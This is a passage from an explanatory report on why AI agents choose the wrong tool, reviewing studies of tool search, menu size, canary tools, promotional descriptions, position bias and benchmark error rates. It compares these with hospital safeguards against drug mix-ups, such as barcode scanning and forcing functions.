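Anthropic does not describe the tasks or give the size of the catalogue, and it does not separate wrong tool choices from other failures. The search also shortens the context before any work begins, from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700 in Anthropic's illustration. Some of the improvement could come from the shorter context rather than from removing distractors.

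Newer figures are hard to find. Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2 but gives no accuracy results for any of them. It says that Claude's choices get worse once more than 30 to 50 tools are available, and it suggests considering tool search for 10 or more tools.

An outside test was much less favourable. Arcade.dev, a company that sells its own tools for agents, loaded 4,027 tools and tried 25 simple requests, such as posting a message to a Slack channel. The search returned the right tool for 14 requests (56%) when it used text patterns and 16 (64%) when it used BM25. It missed both Gmail_SendEmail and Slack_SendMessage.

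Arcade.dev tested only 25 requests, so the BM25 result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 80%. It also scored the results strictly. When the search returned Youtube_SearchForVideos instead of Youtube_SearchVideos, Arcade.dev counted a miss, although the returned tool might have worked. Arcade.dev has a commercial interest in the result, but it published its code.

The two sets of results must come from different conditions. Opus 4.5 could not have scored 88.1% if every task needed a tool that Claude had to search for and the search found it only 64% of the time. Anthropic's catalogue may have been smaller or easier to search, or Claude may have searched again after a miss. Arcade measured only whether the right tool appeared, not how often an agent would have recovered from a miss.

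Tool names affect which tools a search finds as well as which one the agent chooses. The service prefixes that Anthropic recommends help the search, because one search for "slack" then matches all the Slack tools. But a search returns only five tools by default. In Anthropic's example of five connected services, Slack has 11 tools, so a search that matched them all would leave out six unless Claude raised the limit.

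### How many tools to show

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, tested how often menus of different lengths included the right tool. One test used 370 functions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that often gives a model only a few functions per request. The researchers pooled them into one catalogue, so near-duplicates such as calc_area_triangle, calculate_triangle_area and calculate_area were candidates for the same request.

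When a keyword search ranked the tools, the right one was in the top 20 for 87.5% of requests and in the top 50 for 90.8%. When an embedding model ranked them by meaning, the right one was in the top five for 97.5%. Improving the search therefore helped more than lengthening the menu.

The result was worse on ToolBench, a collection of 3,251 real tools. For each request, the researchers assembled 50 candidates: the right tool and others that were hard to distinguish from it. When the candidates were ranked by embedding, the top five included the right tool for only 64.7% of requests, and the top 20 for 77.3%. A menu of only the top five would have made the right choice impossible for more than a third of requests.

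The best menu length also varies from one request to the next. Repantis and colleagues trained a small program to read down the ranked list and decide after each tool whether to stop, giving it a larger reward for including the right tool when the list was shorter. With the keyword search on the Berkeley functions, its lists averaged 7.4 tools and included the right one 90.3% of the time, almost as often as a fixed menu of 50.

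They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lists to choose from. It chose correctly 93.1% of the time from the lists of varying length and 87.1% from the lists of five. The gap was wider when the search had ranked the right tool second to fifth (76.8% against 60.9%). So a capable model can make many errors even when choosing from five tools, at least when a search has picked the five that best match the request. Anthropic's threshold of 30 to 50 tools therefore looks like a rough guide at best.

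These percentages appear to count only requests for which the right tool was on the list, since they are higher than the share of requests for which the program found it. The comparison may therefore make the shorter lists look better than they are, because they could have left out the right tool for some of the harder requests. On ToolBench, the program's lists included the right tool 61.9% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the fixed lists of five. If Sonnet's overall rates applied there, it would be right on 57.6% of requests with the varying lists (0.619 × 0.931) and 56.4% with the fixed ones (0.647 × 0.871), which is almost no difference.

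Repantis and colleagues cite other studies in which models called functions less accurately as the tool catalogue grew or as it gained tools with similar meanings. One of these studies varied the catalogue from a single tool to 11,100. They also cite evidence that standard search models are notably worse at finding tools than at finding documents.

### When near-perfect retrieval is no better than chance

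A search can seem better than it is simply because it returns so much. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, compare a search's success rate with the rate for a menu of the same length picked at random. If $R_q$ of the $N$ tools in a catalogue would suit the task, a random menu of $K$ tools includes at least one of them with probability

$$P_{\text{rand}} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-R_q}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}.$$

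The fraction is the chance that all $K$ tools come from the unsuitable ones. The score is the number of times that the search doubles the random rate:

$$\text{BoR} = \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{obs}}}{P_{\text{rand}}},$$

where BoR stands for "bits over random" and $P_{\text{obs}}$ is the search's own success rate. The table applies this to Anthropic's example of 58 tools, assuming that four would suit the task and that the search never fails.

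| Tools shown | Random menu includes a suitable tool | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 1.7 bits |
| 20 | 83% | 0.28 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 0 bits |

A menu of all 58 tools always includes the right one, no matter how the tools are selected. If a developer reports that a long menu included the right tool 99% of the time, that figure may mostly reflect the menu's length.

Repantis and colleagues also argue that menus like this explain why agents choose wrong tools, but their evidence comes from document search. In the newsgroup messages they searched, about one in 20 counted as relevant, so 100 random messages would nearly always include a relevant one. When they gave a language model 100 search results instead of 10, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 66% to 50% with one search method and from 68% to 58% with another. Each percentage is based on only 50 questions,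 so chance could account for some of the fall.

The argument is weaker for tools than for documents. The score measures what the search put on the menu. The model can still read the descriptions, so a score of zero doesn't mean that it chooses at random. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with all 100 tools on the menu. The scores also depend on the assumption that four tools are suitable. If only one tool fits the task at that step, a perfect five-tool menu scores $\log_2(58/5)$, or 3.5 bits, so the search contributes more than the table suggests. Repantis and colleagues left tests on actual agents for later work.

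### Showing only the next step

Keyword and embedding searches look for tools related to the request, but a related tool can still be wrong at a particular step. *ToolChoiceConfusion* proposed instead filtering tools by what each one needs and produces, a method called causal minimal tool filtering.

Every tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires and the facts it provides. Suppose a user asks an agent to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 pm. The request gives the date, the description of the event and the new time. The tool update_event also requires the event's ID, which the agent doesn't have yet but search_events provides. The filter finds the shortest sequence of tools that will update the event, which is search_events followed by update_event, and shows the model only search_events. Once the agent has the ID, the filter shows only update_event. It never shows create_event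 or delete_event, even though they are also calendar tools.

In symbols, let $s$ be the set of known facts and $g$ the set of facts that make up the goal. Tool $i$ requires the facts $R_i$ and provides the facts $E_i$. The agent can use it if $R_i \subseteq s$, and afterwards the known facts are $s \cup E_i$. The filter checks each usable tool, then each usable sequence of two tools, and so on, until it finds a sequence after which the known facts include $g$. It then shows the first tool in this shortest sequence.

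Babu and Iyer (2026) tested the filter in *ToolMenuBench* with seven models and catalogues of 25, 100 and 250 tools. Their earlier experiment in *ToolChoiceConfusion* used four models, 102 tasks and a catalogue of 100 tools. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed.

| Tools on the menu | *ToolChoiceConfusion* | *ToolMenuBench* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83% | 32.1% |
| Top 5 by keyword | 61% | 22.1% |
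| Top 10 by keyword | 72% | 22.4% |
| Every tool the agent could use now | 65% | 24.0% |
| Tools on a path to the goal | 99% | 24.0% |
| Only the next tool on the shortest path | 99% | 85.7% |

In both experiments, a short menu based on keywords was worse than no filter. This is the clearest evidence that cutting the menu can do harm. In the earlier experiment, the five-tool keyword menu also raised wrong-tool calls from 1.25 to 2.36 per task.

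The success of the causal filter is harder to interpret. It showed the model an average of 0.99 tools per step, so it had in effect already chosen the tool, and the model mainly had to fill in the arguments. Babu and Iyer wrote the contracts by hand, invented the tools and tasks, and simulated the results of each call in software. The simulation updated the known facts using the same contracts that the filter used for planning, so the filter had a perfect description of its environment. A developer of a real agent would have to write contracts for other companies' tools and keep them correct as those tools changed. Babu and Iyer designed a test of faulty contracts but have not yet reported results from it.

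Success also seems to have depended on more than the choice of tool. The causal filter in *ToolMenuBench* rarely left more than one tool on the menu. With it, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed every task, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 62.2% and made 1.17 wrong-tool calls per task. Babu and Iyer mention differences in how models follow instructions, format their calls and refuse requests. These differences may also help explain why the full menu scored 83% in one experiment and 32.1% in the other. The improvement to 85.7% is therefore probably a poor guide to what another developer would gain.

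The filter ignores tool names, an advantage that better names can't provide. On a version of the test full of near-duplicate tools, agents that used it completed 90.6% of tasks. But it can separate near-duplicates only if their contracts differ. If the contracts for notification-send-user and notification-send-channel both give the result only as "message sent", the filter can't distinguish them. Whoever writes the contracts must notice the difference between a private message and a public one, just as whoever writes the descriptions must.

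*ToolMenuBench* also offers a rough test of the danger that the Vanderbilt case illustrates. High-impact tools, such as ones that send or delete something, appeared 207 times per task on the full menu but only 7 times on the five-tool keyword menu. Yet the agents' premature actions, meaning calls to tools before the conditions for using them were in place, rose from 0.04 to 0.87 per task with the shorter menu. The earlier experiment found no such increase (0.03 per task with either menu), so the effect may depend on the tasks. But a developer who counts only how many dangerous tools a search hides could miss such an increase.

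### When the right tool is missing

If an agent's search misses the right tool, the agent can search again, stop, or use the closest tool it found. Nobody appears to have published how often current agents do each. The experiments with keyword menus show what can happen when an agent can't search again or stop. *ToolChoiceConfusion* required the model to choose exactly one tool from the menu and didn't let it ask for others. If the right tool was missing, the model could only call a wrong one or fail the task.

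The ability to search again makes a large difference. Let $r$ be the chance that the first search finds the right tool and $c$ the chance that the model chooses it once shown. If the first search fails, let $n$ be the chance that the model notices and searches again, and $r_2$ the chance that the second search succeeds. Then

$$P(C) = rc + (1-r)\,n\,r_2\,c.$$

In the earlier example, the poor search found the right tool 75% of the time, and the agent chose correctly 71% of the time overall. If the agent detects 80% of the failed searches and its second search succeeds 60% of the time, overall accuracy rises to 83%, compared with 80% for the full menu. If it detects none of them, accuracy stays at 71%.

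How easily a model can detect that the right tool is missing depends on what the search returns. When Anthropic's search matches nothing, it returns an empty list, which makes the gap obvious. A search by embeddings normally returns the closest tools, however poor the match, unless the developer sets a minimum score. The model then receives five plausible tools and no sign that the right one is missing.

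Even an empty list of search results can mislead. The Vanderbilt nurse's first search returned nothing, and she took this as a reason to search more widely, when the problem was that the cabinet listed the drug under a different name. ISMP advises hospitals to teach staff to check whether they are searching by brand or generic name before they resort to an override. When a tool search finds nothing, it could help an agent in a similar way by listing the services the catalogue covers and suggesting that the agent try other words.

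Developers can also make misses less likely. Anthropic recommends always keeping the three to five most-used tools on the menu, listing the available kinds of tool in the agent's instructions, and writing descriptions in the words that users choose. The description of notification-send-user, for example, could include "message", "tell" and "notify". Similarly, listing midazolam under Versed as well would make the drug easier to find. But if the developer adds the same words to notification-send-channel, every search for those words will return both tools, and the model will again have to tell them apart.

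A developer can test what a particular agent does when a search misses the right tool by removing that tool from the catalogue, running the usual requests, and counting how often the agent searches again, asks the user, or calls a different tool.

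## Is the fault in the label or in the model that reads it?

A model can have the right tool available and still not call it. The tool's name or description may not make clear what it does, in which case a developer should rewrite the text. But the model may also identify the right tool and call another one anyway, and then better wording can help only to a limited extent.

### Attending to one tool and calling another

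When a language model works out its next token, it draws on some of the earlier tokens in its context more than others. It gives each earlier token $i$ a relevance score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Researchers call these weights attention. A model computes many sets of them for every token it writes. A researcher can add up the weights on each tool's definition to see which definition the model draws on most as it chooses.

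Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, measured how much attention three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters gave each tool on 300 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The models chose the wrong function in 198 of 900 attempts. In 80% of these failures, the correct tool had received more attention than any other, compared with 21% expected by chance. It had received less attention than the chosen tool in only about 10% of failures, so the models had rarely overlooked it.

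Chen then tried several ways of repairing the same failures.

| Change | Failures fixed | Correct choices broken | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0% |
| List the correct tool first | 18.2% | 5.1% | 78.0% |
| List the correct tool twice | 16.7% | 4.1% | 78.4% |
| Raise the probability of its name | 59.1% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Raise the attention on its definition | 90.9% | 2.7% | 95.9% |
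| Steer the model's internal state towards it | 90.9% | 1.9% | 96.6% |
| In close cases, choose the tool with the most attention | 64.6% | 3.0% | 89.9% |

Changing the prompt fixed at most 23% of the failures, and at most 18% when Chen pooled the three models. Listing the correct tool first fixed 36 failures but caused 36 new ones. Changes inside the model fixed 59% to 91%.

The 91% needs careful interpretation, though, because every change except the last required knowing which tool was correct. The attention boost was also very large. Chen added 8 to the scores of the tokens in the correct definition, which multiplies their weight relative to other tokens by $e^8$, or about 3,000. When Chen boosted a wrong tool instead, the models tended to choose that one. The boost therefore shows that attention can control the choice, but not that the model had already settled on the right tool.

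The last row is better evidence, because that method wasn't given the correct answer. It was applied only when the model's top two choices were close in probability, and it picked whichever of the top three had received the most attention. Its success suggests that these models contained useful information about the right tool that didn't reach their output. But the method lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points in a test with several steps, so it isn't ready for use in agents.

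The way Chen measured choices also produced many of the failures. Chen calculated how probable each candidate name was and took the most probable, instead of letting the models write their calls. When the models wrote freely, they named the right function 92.9% of the time and made about a third as many errors. In that setting, a gentler boost fixed 67% of the errors but broke 4% of the correct choices, for a net gain of about one percentage point. The boost did not make the arguments more accurate.

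Both prompt changes showed the model the same definitions, either in a different place or a second time, without changing their wording. Renaming tools with PA-Tool did change the wording, and it helped Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Chen used, though on a different benchmark. Chen therefore shows that making a tool more prominent helps little, but doesn't establish a limit on what better wording can do.

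Other researchers have found the same kind of hidden information with a different method. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) looks at the hidden state, the list of numbers a model computes at each token. The researchers averaged the hidden states from a few requests for each tool and used the averages to predict which tool a new request needed. When they added the difference between two tools' averages to the hidden state, the model wrote the other tool's name in 56% to 78% of pairs, across eight models.

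These methods might eventually help distinguish slips from mistakes in agents. If a model's hidden state points to notification-send-user and the model writes notification-send-channel, that looks more like a slip. Attention alone is weaker evidence, since a model could attend to a tool's definition while ruling it out. The methods need access to a model's internal workings, which the makers of the leading commercial models don't give to outsiders.

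### Tools planted as traps

A researcher without that access can still give several models the same menu of tools and compare their errors. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) took 12 ordinary tools, such as web search and file reading, and made flawed copies of them, which they call canaries. Each canary has one of six kinds of flaw, so a wrong choice also shows which kind the model missed.

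They ran eight models on 120 tasks, three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 8,640 runs. The conditions were: no canaries, kinds of canary selected for each task, and all six kinds. For the selected kinds, the table shows the share of tasks on which a model called a canary of that kind at least once. Six of the models are hosted, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Flaw in the planted tool | Example | Six hosted models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
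|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims greater power | advanced_news_search | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Needs authorisation but doesn't mention it | private_read_file | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Too narrow | get_forecast_mumbai | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Paraphrased look-alike with old data | find_online, for web_search | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Out of date | news_search_2023 | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Requires an argument the agent can't supply | get_weather_v2 | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

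Anand and Chattaraj measure a model's overall susceptibility as the average share of its tool calls that went to canaries. It ranged from 0.010 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.378 for Llama 3.1 8B. Opus called a canary in 11 of 360 runs, and Llama did in 162. Both read the same text, so the difference must come from the models, as the faulty-chooser explanation predicts.

The results by type are more informative than the totals. Of the types tested, the paraphrased look-alikes are most like confusable drug names, and the hosted models called them on only about one task in 50. The same models called tools presented as more powerful ten times as often. GPT-4.1, for example, used advanced_convert_units to convert five miles to kilometres.

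The stronger, hosted models mostly avoided four of the six kinds of trap. In those four, the tool's definition revealed the flaw by mentioning cached data or an old date, requiring a key the agent didn't have, or limiting the tool to one city. The models fell more often for the other two kinds, whose descriptions exaggerated what the tool could do or left out a requirement. A model that reads carefully can detect a flaw the text reveals, but careful reading helps less when the text is misleading. Among strong models, more of the remaining fault therefore seems to lie in the label.

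The models are still partly at fault. Much of the 21.6% average comes from GPT-4.1, which called the tools claiming greater power on 57.9% of tasks. The other five hosted models averaged about 14%, and Opus 4.8 almost never called those tools. The plain tool was also available, so a model could avoid the mistake by choosing the simplest tool that would do the job, such as a basic converter for converting miles.

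Some calls to a canary may also be reasonable, since someone who wanted a forecast for Mumbai might well choose get_forecast_mumbai. Still, the wrong choices often mattered. Agents that went on to call a correct tool completed the task 52% of the time, compared with 16% for agents that didn't. Part of that gap may exist because stronger models are better at both recovering and finishing tasks.

The best way to separate the label's effect from the model's is to show several models the same menu in different wordings, and Anand and Chattaraj came close to doing this. They toned down the descriptions of three kinds of canary, for example by replacing a claim of "research-grade accuracy" with "extended precision". Opus 4.8 did well with both versions, which again points to a difference between models. But most of the models also called fewer canaries after the change, which points to the label.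 GPT-4.1 still called the tools presented as more powerful on 49.2% of tasks. The tools had kept their old names, so the word "advanced" could still influence its choice.

### Names that promise too much

Drug regulators treat exaggeration in a name as a separate problem from similarity. Under US law, a drug is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading, and the labelling includes the brand name. FDA guidance gives the example of a name that contains or sounds like "cure" for a drug that only treats the symptoms of a chronic disease. The guidance also cites a regulation against fanciful names that suggest unique effectiveness when the drug is a common substance. Advanced_convert_units, the name of an ordinary unit converter, is a fair software equivalent.

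If a company checks a proposed drug name for exaggerated claims, FDA recommends doing so separately from the check for mix-ups, so that neither review biases the other. The guidance isn't binding, and the agency judges each name individually. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, FDA's drug promotion office looks for names that overstate safety or efficacy or claim superiority without evidence. The agency has also planned research on how names that overstate efficacy affect people, so it presumably doesn't consider that question settled.

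Advice on tool names is mainly about making tools distinct and easy to understand. Exaggeration gets less attention, although a tool's author may have a commercial reason to write a description that attracts more calls.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, measured how much praise with no checkable facts affects a model's choice of tool. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, picked one of two tools for each request. Adding several kinds of praise to one tool's description, such as calling it "world-class", raised that tool's share of the choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. Adding a real specification instead raised it by only 28 points for nano.

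Praise had no effect when the mismatch was obvious, and neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the right region or language. Praise did have an effect when the mismatch was numerical. If the praised tool's limit was too small for the task, nano chose it 51% of the time, up from 16% without the praise, and mini chose it 21% of the time, up from zero. The worst case was a request involving a 300 MB file, with one tool limited to 5 MB and the other to 2 GB. Nano picked the 5 MB tool half the time even without praise and 80% with it.

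The label and the model both contributed to the errors. When the descriptions contained no praise, nano chose the capable tool 84% of the time, so it could usually compare the numbers. When the weaker tool was praised, nano was right only 49% of the time. Putting the limits in separate fields and removing the praise raised that to 88%. Mini chose correctly more often than nano with the same praise, and improved only when Wang removed it.

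These findings cover two small models, and the main results are provisional because raters haven't finished checking whether the phrases are empty praise. In an earlier, looser test with tools that were otherwise the same, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the description with more sales language 68% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 chose it 95% of the time. Susceptibility to praise varies between models, as it does with canaries, but all five models in that test were susceptible.

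Warning agents in their instructions that some tools came from commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one model in five. Wang therefore argues that registries, the public catalogues where agents find tools, should list each tool's limits in standard fields and keep sales text away from agents. Tool authors have little reason to stop praising their own tools, because praise brings a tool more calls whatever other authors do. Somebody would also have to verify the fields, as FDA reviewers check a drug's claims against its trial results, and nobody has tested that kind of checking for tools.

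### When any of the tools would do

Near-duplicate tools often differ in ways that don't matter for a request, so any choice is correct and it is easier to see what else influences the model. In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that any of the five tools could handle. They ran each request five times, reordering the tools so that each appeared once in each position.

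A model with no preferences would choose each of the $K$ tools equally often. The researchers measure the departure from that as

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|,$$

where $P_i$ is the share of choices that went to tool $i$. With five tools, a model that always chose the same one would score 0.8. A model that chose one tool 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time would score 0.4. The same formula works for positions in the list.

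Seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 for preferring particular tools, and most of them favoured the same ones. A preference shared by models from different companies probably has something to do with the tools' text.

Blankenstein and colleagues replaced parts of the tools' text with random characters to see which parts affected the models' choices. Scrambling the descriptions and parameters together shifted the choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 more than scrambling the names did, and changing names had less predictable effects. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools also swapped their popularity in some groups, but changed very little in others. A developer who can improve only one part of a label should probably start with the description. People choosing a drug from an order screen often see little more than its name and strength, which may be one reason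 names matter so much in medicine.

The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the requests in meaning, but even combined with six other features in a regression, it left more than 60% of the variation unexplained for every model. The number of promotional words in a description had no clear effect, which seems to contradict Wang. The likely reason is that the regression covered only 50 tools, and real descriptions differ in many ways at once. Adding praise to an otherwise identical description is a much more sensitive test.

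Familiarity also had an effect. Clinicians tend to favour common drug names, and Blankenstein and colleagues tested whether exposure could create a similar preference in a model. They trained Qwen3-8B on a further 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-detection tool. The tool's share of choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% expected if the model chose at random, so familiarity was only part of the explanation.

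A tool's position in the list could matter more than its text. The position scores ranged from 0.17 for a large Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A model would score 0.50 if it chose the tool in one position 70% of the time and split its other choices equally among the remaining positions. Position tended to matter most when no tool in the group was a clear favourite. Wang found the same tendency. When two tools had identical descriptions, nano and mini chose the first about 86% of the time, but order made no difference to nano when only one tool covered the right place or language.

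Not every model chooses the first option more often. In Wang's exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral descriptions only 21% of the time, so putting the most important tool at the top won't help every model.

Position bias is harmless when a model chooses between two equally good weather services, but it is more worrying when the tools differ in a way that the request leaves open. If a user says "tell the team" and it's unclear whether to use notification-send-user or notification-send-channel, their order in the list may determine which one the model picks. Shuffling the list for each session would keep the model from always favoring the same tool, but it wouldn't make the choice better informed. The agent should ask the user what they meant when the request is this unclear.

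Blankenstein and colleagues suggest a way to remove both kinds of bias. A smaller model first lists the tools that could do the job, and software then picks one of them at random. In their test, 99.6% of the listed tools were suitable, though the lists left out 11% of the suitable ones. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average of the tool and position bias scores fell from 0.38 to 0.09. The method suits interchangeable tools, but if the smaller model wrongly lists both notification tools, the random pick will send about half of the private messages to the whole channel.

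### How often do leading models choose wrongly?

There seems to be no published wrong-tool rate for the strongest models of late 2026. The best available figures come from benchmarks that test somewhat older models and define the error differently.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, tested 57 models on 1,024 tasks based on real conversations, in which users leave things out and change the subject. They sorted the failed tasks by type of error. The category closest to a wrong-tool error is "Wrong Name / Missing Info". Multiplying its share of a model's failures by the model's failure rate gives the share of all tasks that failed this way.

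| Model | Share of failed tasks | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.8% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 | 13.1% | 6.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Grok-4 | 24.1% | 12.0% |
| xLAM-2-70B | 30.7% | 15.7% |

These are probably overestimates of the wrong-tool rate, since the category seems to include calls that an agent made before it had the necessary information. The models also failed in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate in the table, but refusals made up a third of its failures, and a model that refuses more often has fewer chances to choose the wrong tool. GPT-5's most common failure was making redundant calls. xLAM-2-70B had the highest rate even though its developers trained it specifically to use tools, so specialised training does not guarantee better choices.

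*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark, gives a much lower figure for one kind of look-alike. Agents called the right tool on the wrong server, as when two services both offer a tool called "search", in 108 of 54,000 runs, or 0.2%. In a separate test with five models, the rate stayed at about 1% even when every distractor had the same name as a tool the task needed. This is a narrow type of error, and the menu always included the right tools, so the results don't cover cases where a tool search misses one. But they are strong evidence that identical names rarely confuse capable agents when other information distinguishes the tools.

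The best models also seem to rarely name tools that don't exist. Leading models seldom did so in *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents long tasks with an average of 70 tools to choose from. Even so, the best model at the time completed only 38.6% of the tasks.

Much of the remaining difficulty seems to be in combining tool calls. In *DynamicMCPBench*, most failures were related to the length of the task and how its steps fitted together. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) found that average task completion ranged from 20% in healthcare to 61% in industrial tasks, while the quality of tool selection hardly changed, so the choice of tool wasn't the main reason the healthcare tasks were hard.

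However, the selection scores in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* were not especially high, ranging from 0.61 to 0.67 on F1, a measure that combines the share of the agent's chosen tools that were needed with the share of the needed tools that it chose. If those two shares were equal, at least a third of the chosen tools would have been unnecessary. The benchmark's conclusion that models generally identify the right tools therefore looks generous, though the models included several small open ones, so this may not apply to the leading commercial models.

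On balance, greater capability seems to be removing the kind of error that most resembles a drug mix-up. Strong models rarely pick the wrong tool because of a paraphrased name or a duplicate on another server, and adding canaries did not significantly change how many tasks Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 completed. The errors that persist in stronger models have more to do with exaggerated or incomplete descriptions, ambiguous requests and the order of steps, so making the names less alike would do little to prevent them.

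That progress applies only to agents that run on the stronger models. Companies often use smaller models for routine work because they are cheaper and faster. Llama 3.1 8B called an out-of-date tool on about a quarter of the tasks where one was available, compared with less than 1% for the hosted models. A company that moved an agent to a smaller model could therefore bring back errors its developers thought they had fixed, without changing any tools.

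## Do barriers at the moment of action work better than labels?

Software that blocks an agent from deleting a record works the same way whether the agent runs on a strong model or a weak one, and whether a confusing name or a misread description led to the call. Barriers therefore suit a developer who expects to change models, as long as the barriers stop the errors that matter and people don't find ways around them. Hospitals have long experience with whether barriers meet these two conditions.

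### Forcing functions

In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), Norman calls the strongest barriers forcing functions. A forcing function blocks an action until a condition is met, or makes the wrong action impossible. Some make people do things in the right order, as when an automatic car stays in Park until the driver presses the brake pedal. Others keep people away from danger. In many US buildings, a stairway gate at the ground floor keeps people fleeing a fire from continuing into the basement.

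A warning works only if somebody notices it and acts on it. A driver can ignore a warning light, but one who forgets to press the brake pedal can't shift the car out of Park.

ISMP ranks safety measures largely by how little they depend on people's memory and attention. The current ranking appears in ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP's Hierarchy of Effectiveness* (2026).

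| Rank | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Forcing functions, barriers, automation | A syringe that doesn't fit the wrong tube |
| Medium | Standard procedures, double checks, alerts, checklists | A second person checks a high-risk drug |
| Low | Policies, training, reference material, advice to be careful | A reminder to always read the label |

The high-ranking measures usually cost more and take longer to introduce, which is one reason hospitals often settle for training. ISMP advises using measures from several levels together.

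The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* also puts forcing functions at the top. It places removing look-alikes and sound-alikes in the middle, so it ranks barriers above labels. Double checks are at the bottom, one level lower than in ISMP's ranking. Neither ranking includes error rates for each measure. Both summarise what human factors specialists expect to work, and those expectations still need testing.

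### Connectors, potassium chloride and barcodes

A hospital patient may have one tube running into a vein and another into the stomach. Feeding syringes with ENFit connectors don't attach to the standard ports on intravenous tubing, so a nurse who reaches for the wrong tube can't inject the contents into a vein. NRFit connectors provide the same protection for injections near the spine, and neither design requires anyone to read or remember anything. But these connectors prevent only wrong-route errors, so a feeding syringe that contains the wrong medicine still fits the feeding tube.

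Concentrated potassium chloride can stop the heart if injected undiluted, and its vials can look much like those of the harmless salt water that nurses use to dilute other drugs. Many hospitals therefore keep the concentrate in the pharmacy and send diluted bags to the wards, so ward nurses can't pick up the concentrate by mistake. Pharmacy staff can still confuse the vials, but far fewer people handle them there. This barrier also changes the menu, since it removes the dangerous option from the place where most of the choices happen.

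With barcode scanning, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and a computer compares them with the patient's orders. This detects a wrong drug even if its name looks nothing like the right one. But scanning can't catch a wrong order, so if a doctor has ordered hydralazine for a patient who needs hydroxyzine, the scan will confirm the hydralazine. Scanning is also weaker than a connector because the nurse can usually skip it or override the warning, though ISMP still ranks it high, under automation.

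### What barcoding achieved

In *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), observers watched staff at an academic medical centre give 14,041 doses, some on units with barcode scanning and some on units that didn't have it yet. Excluding timing errors, staff made errors with 11.5% of doses without scanning and 6.8% with it, a 41% reduction. Errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%.

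The scanners came with an electronic record of which drugs each patient should get and when. Errors in copying out orders fell from 6.1% to zero, probably because of this record, which may also explain some of the fall in other errors. The study didn't assign units at random, and its main figures combine wrong drugs with wrong doses, missed doses and other errors.

*Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* (Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues, 2021) found a smaller improvement on six wards of a Dutch hospital. The hospital introduced scanning together with a machine that packs each dose in its own labelled bag. Errors fell from 19.5% of doses to 15.8%, and the number of potentially harmful errors fell from 44 to 5. Most of the improvement was in missed doses and wrong doses, while other types of error, including giving a drug that nobody had ordered, stayed at similar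 rates. The scanners didn't check the number of tablets, so the fall in wrong doses more likely came from the packaging.

*Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow*, a 2025 study, reports that wrong-drug dispensing errors fell by 57%, from 0.0030% to 0.0013%, at a hospital that introduced barcoding and other changes in stages. The changes made before barcoding may explain much of the drop, because only errors of technique fell significantly between the stage just before barcoding and the one after it. The starting rate is also more than forty times lower than the 0.13% that observers have found in US pharmacies, which suggests that the hospital's records missed most errors.

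Barcoding has better support than Tall Man lettering. Observers on hospital wards saw fewer errors after barcoding was introduced, while a study of 42 children's hospitals found no drop in errors after Tall Man lettering came into use. The comparison is loose, though, because the children's hospital study didn't count errors at the bedside. For wrong-drug errors, the case for barcoding relies more on how it works than on these results.

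### Asking what the drug is for

Galanter and colleagues tested a check on the doctor's order itself, which a barcode scanner doesn't verify. When a prescriber ordered certain drugs for a patient whose list of medical problems had no matching diagnosis, the computer displayed an alert requesting one. For example, ordering the diabetes drug metformin triggered the alert if the patient's list didn't include diabetes. The prescriber could add a diagnosis, cancel the order, or click OK and continue.

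The alert appeared 127,458 times in almost six years. A program found 731 cases where the prescriber dropped the order and, within five minutes, ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient. Two clinicians then read the records and kept only the cases where the first drug had no plausible use. That left 176 intercepted errors, or 1.4 per thousand alerts.

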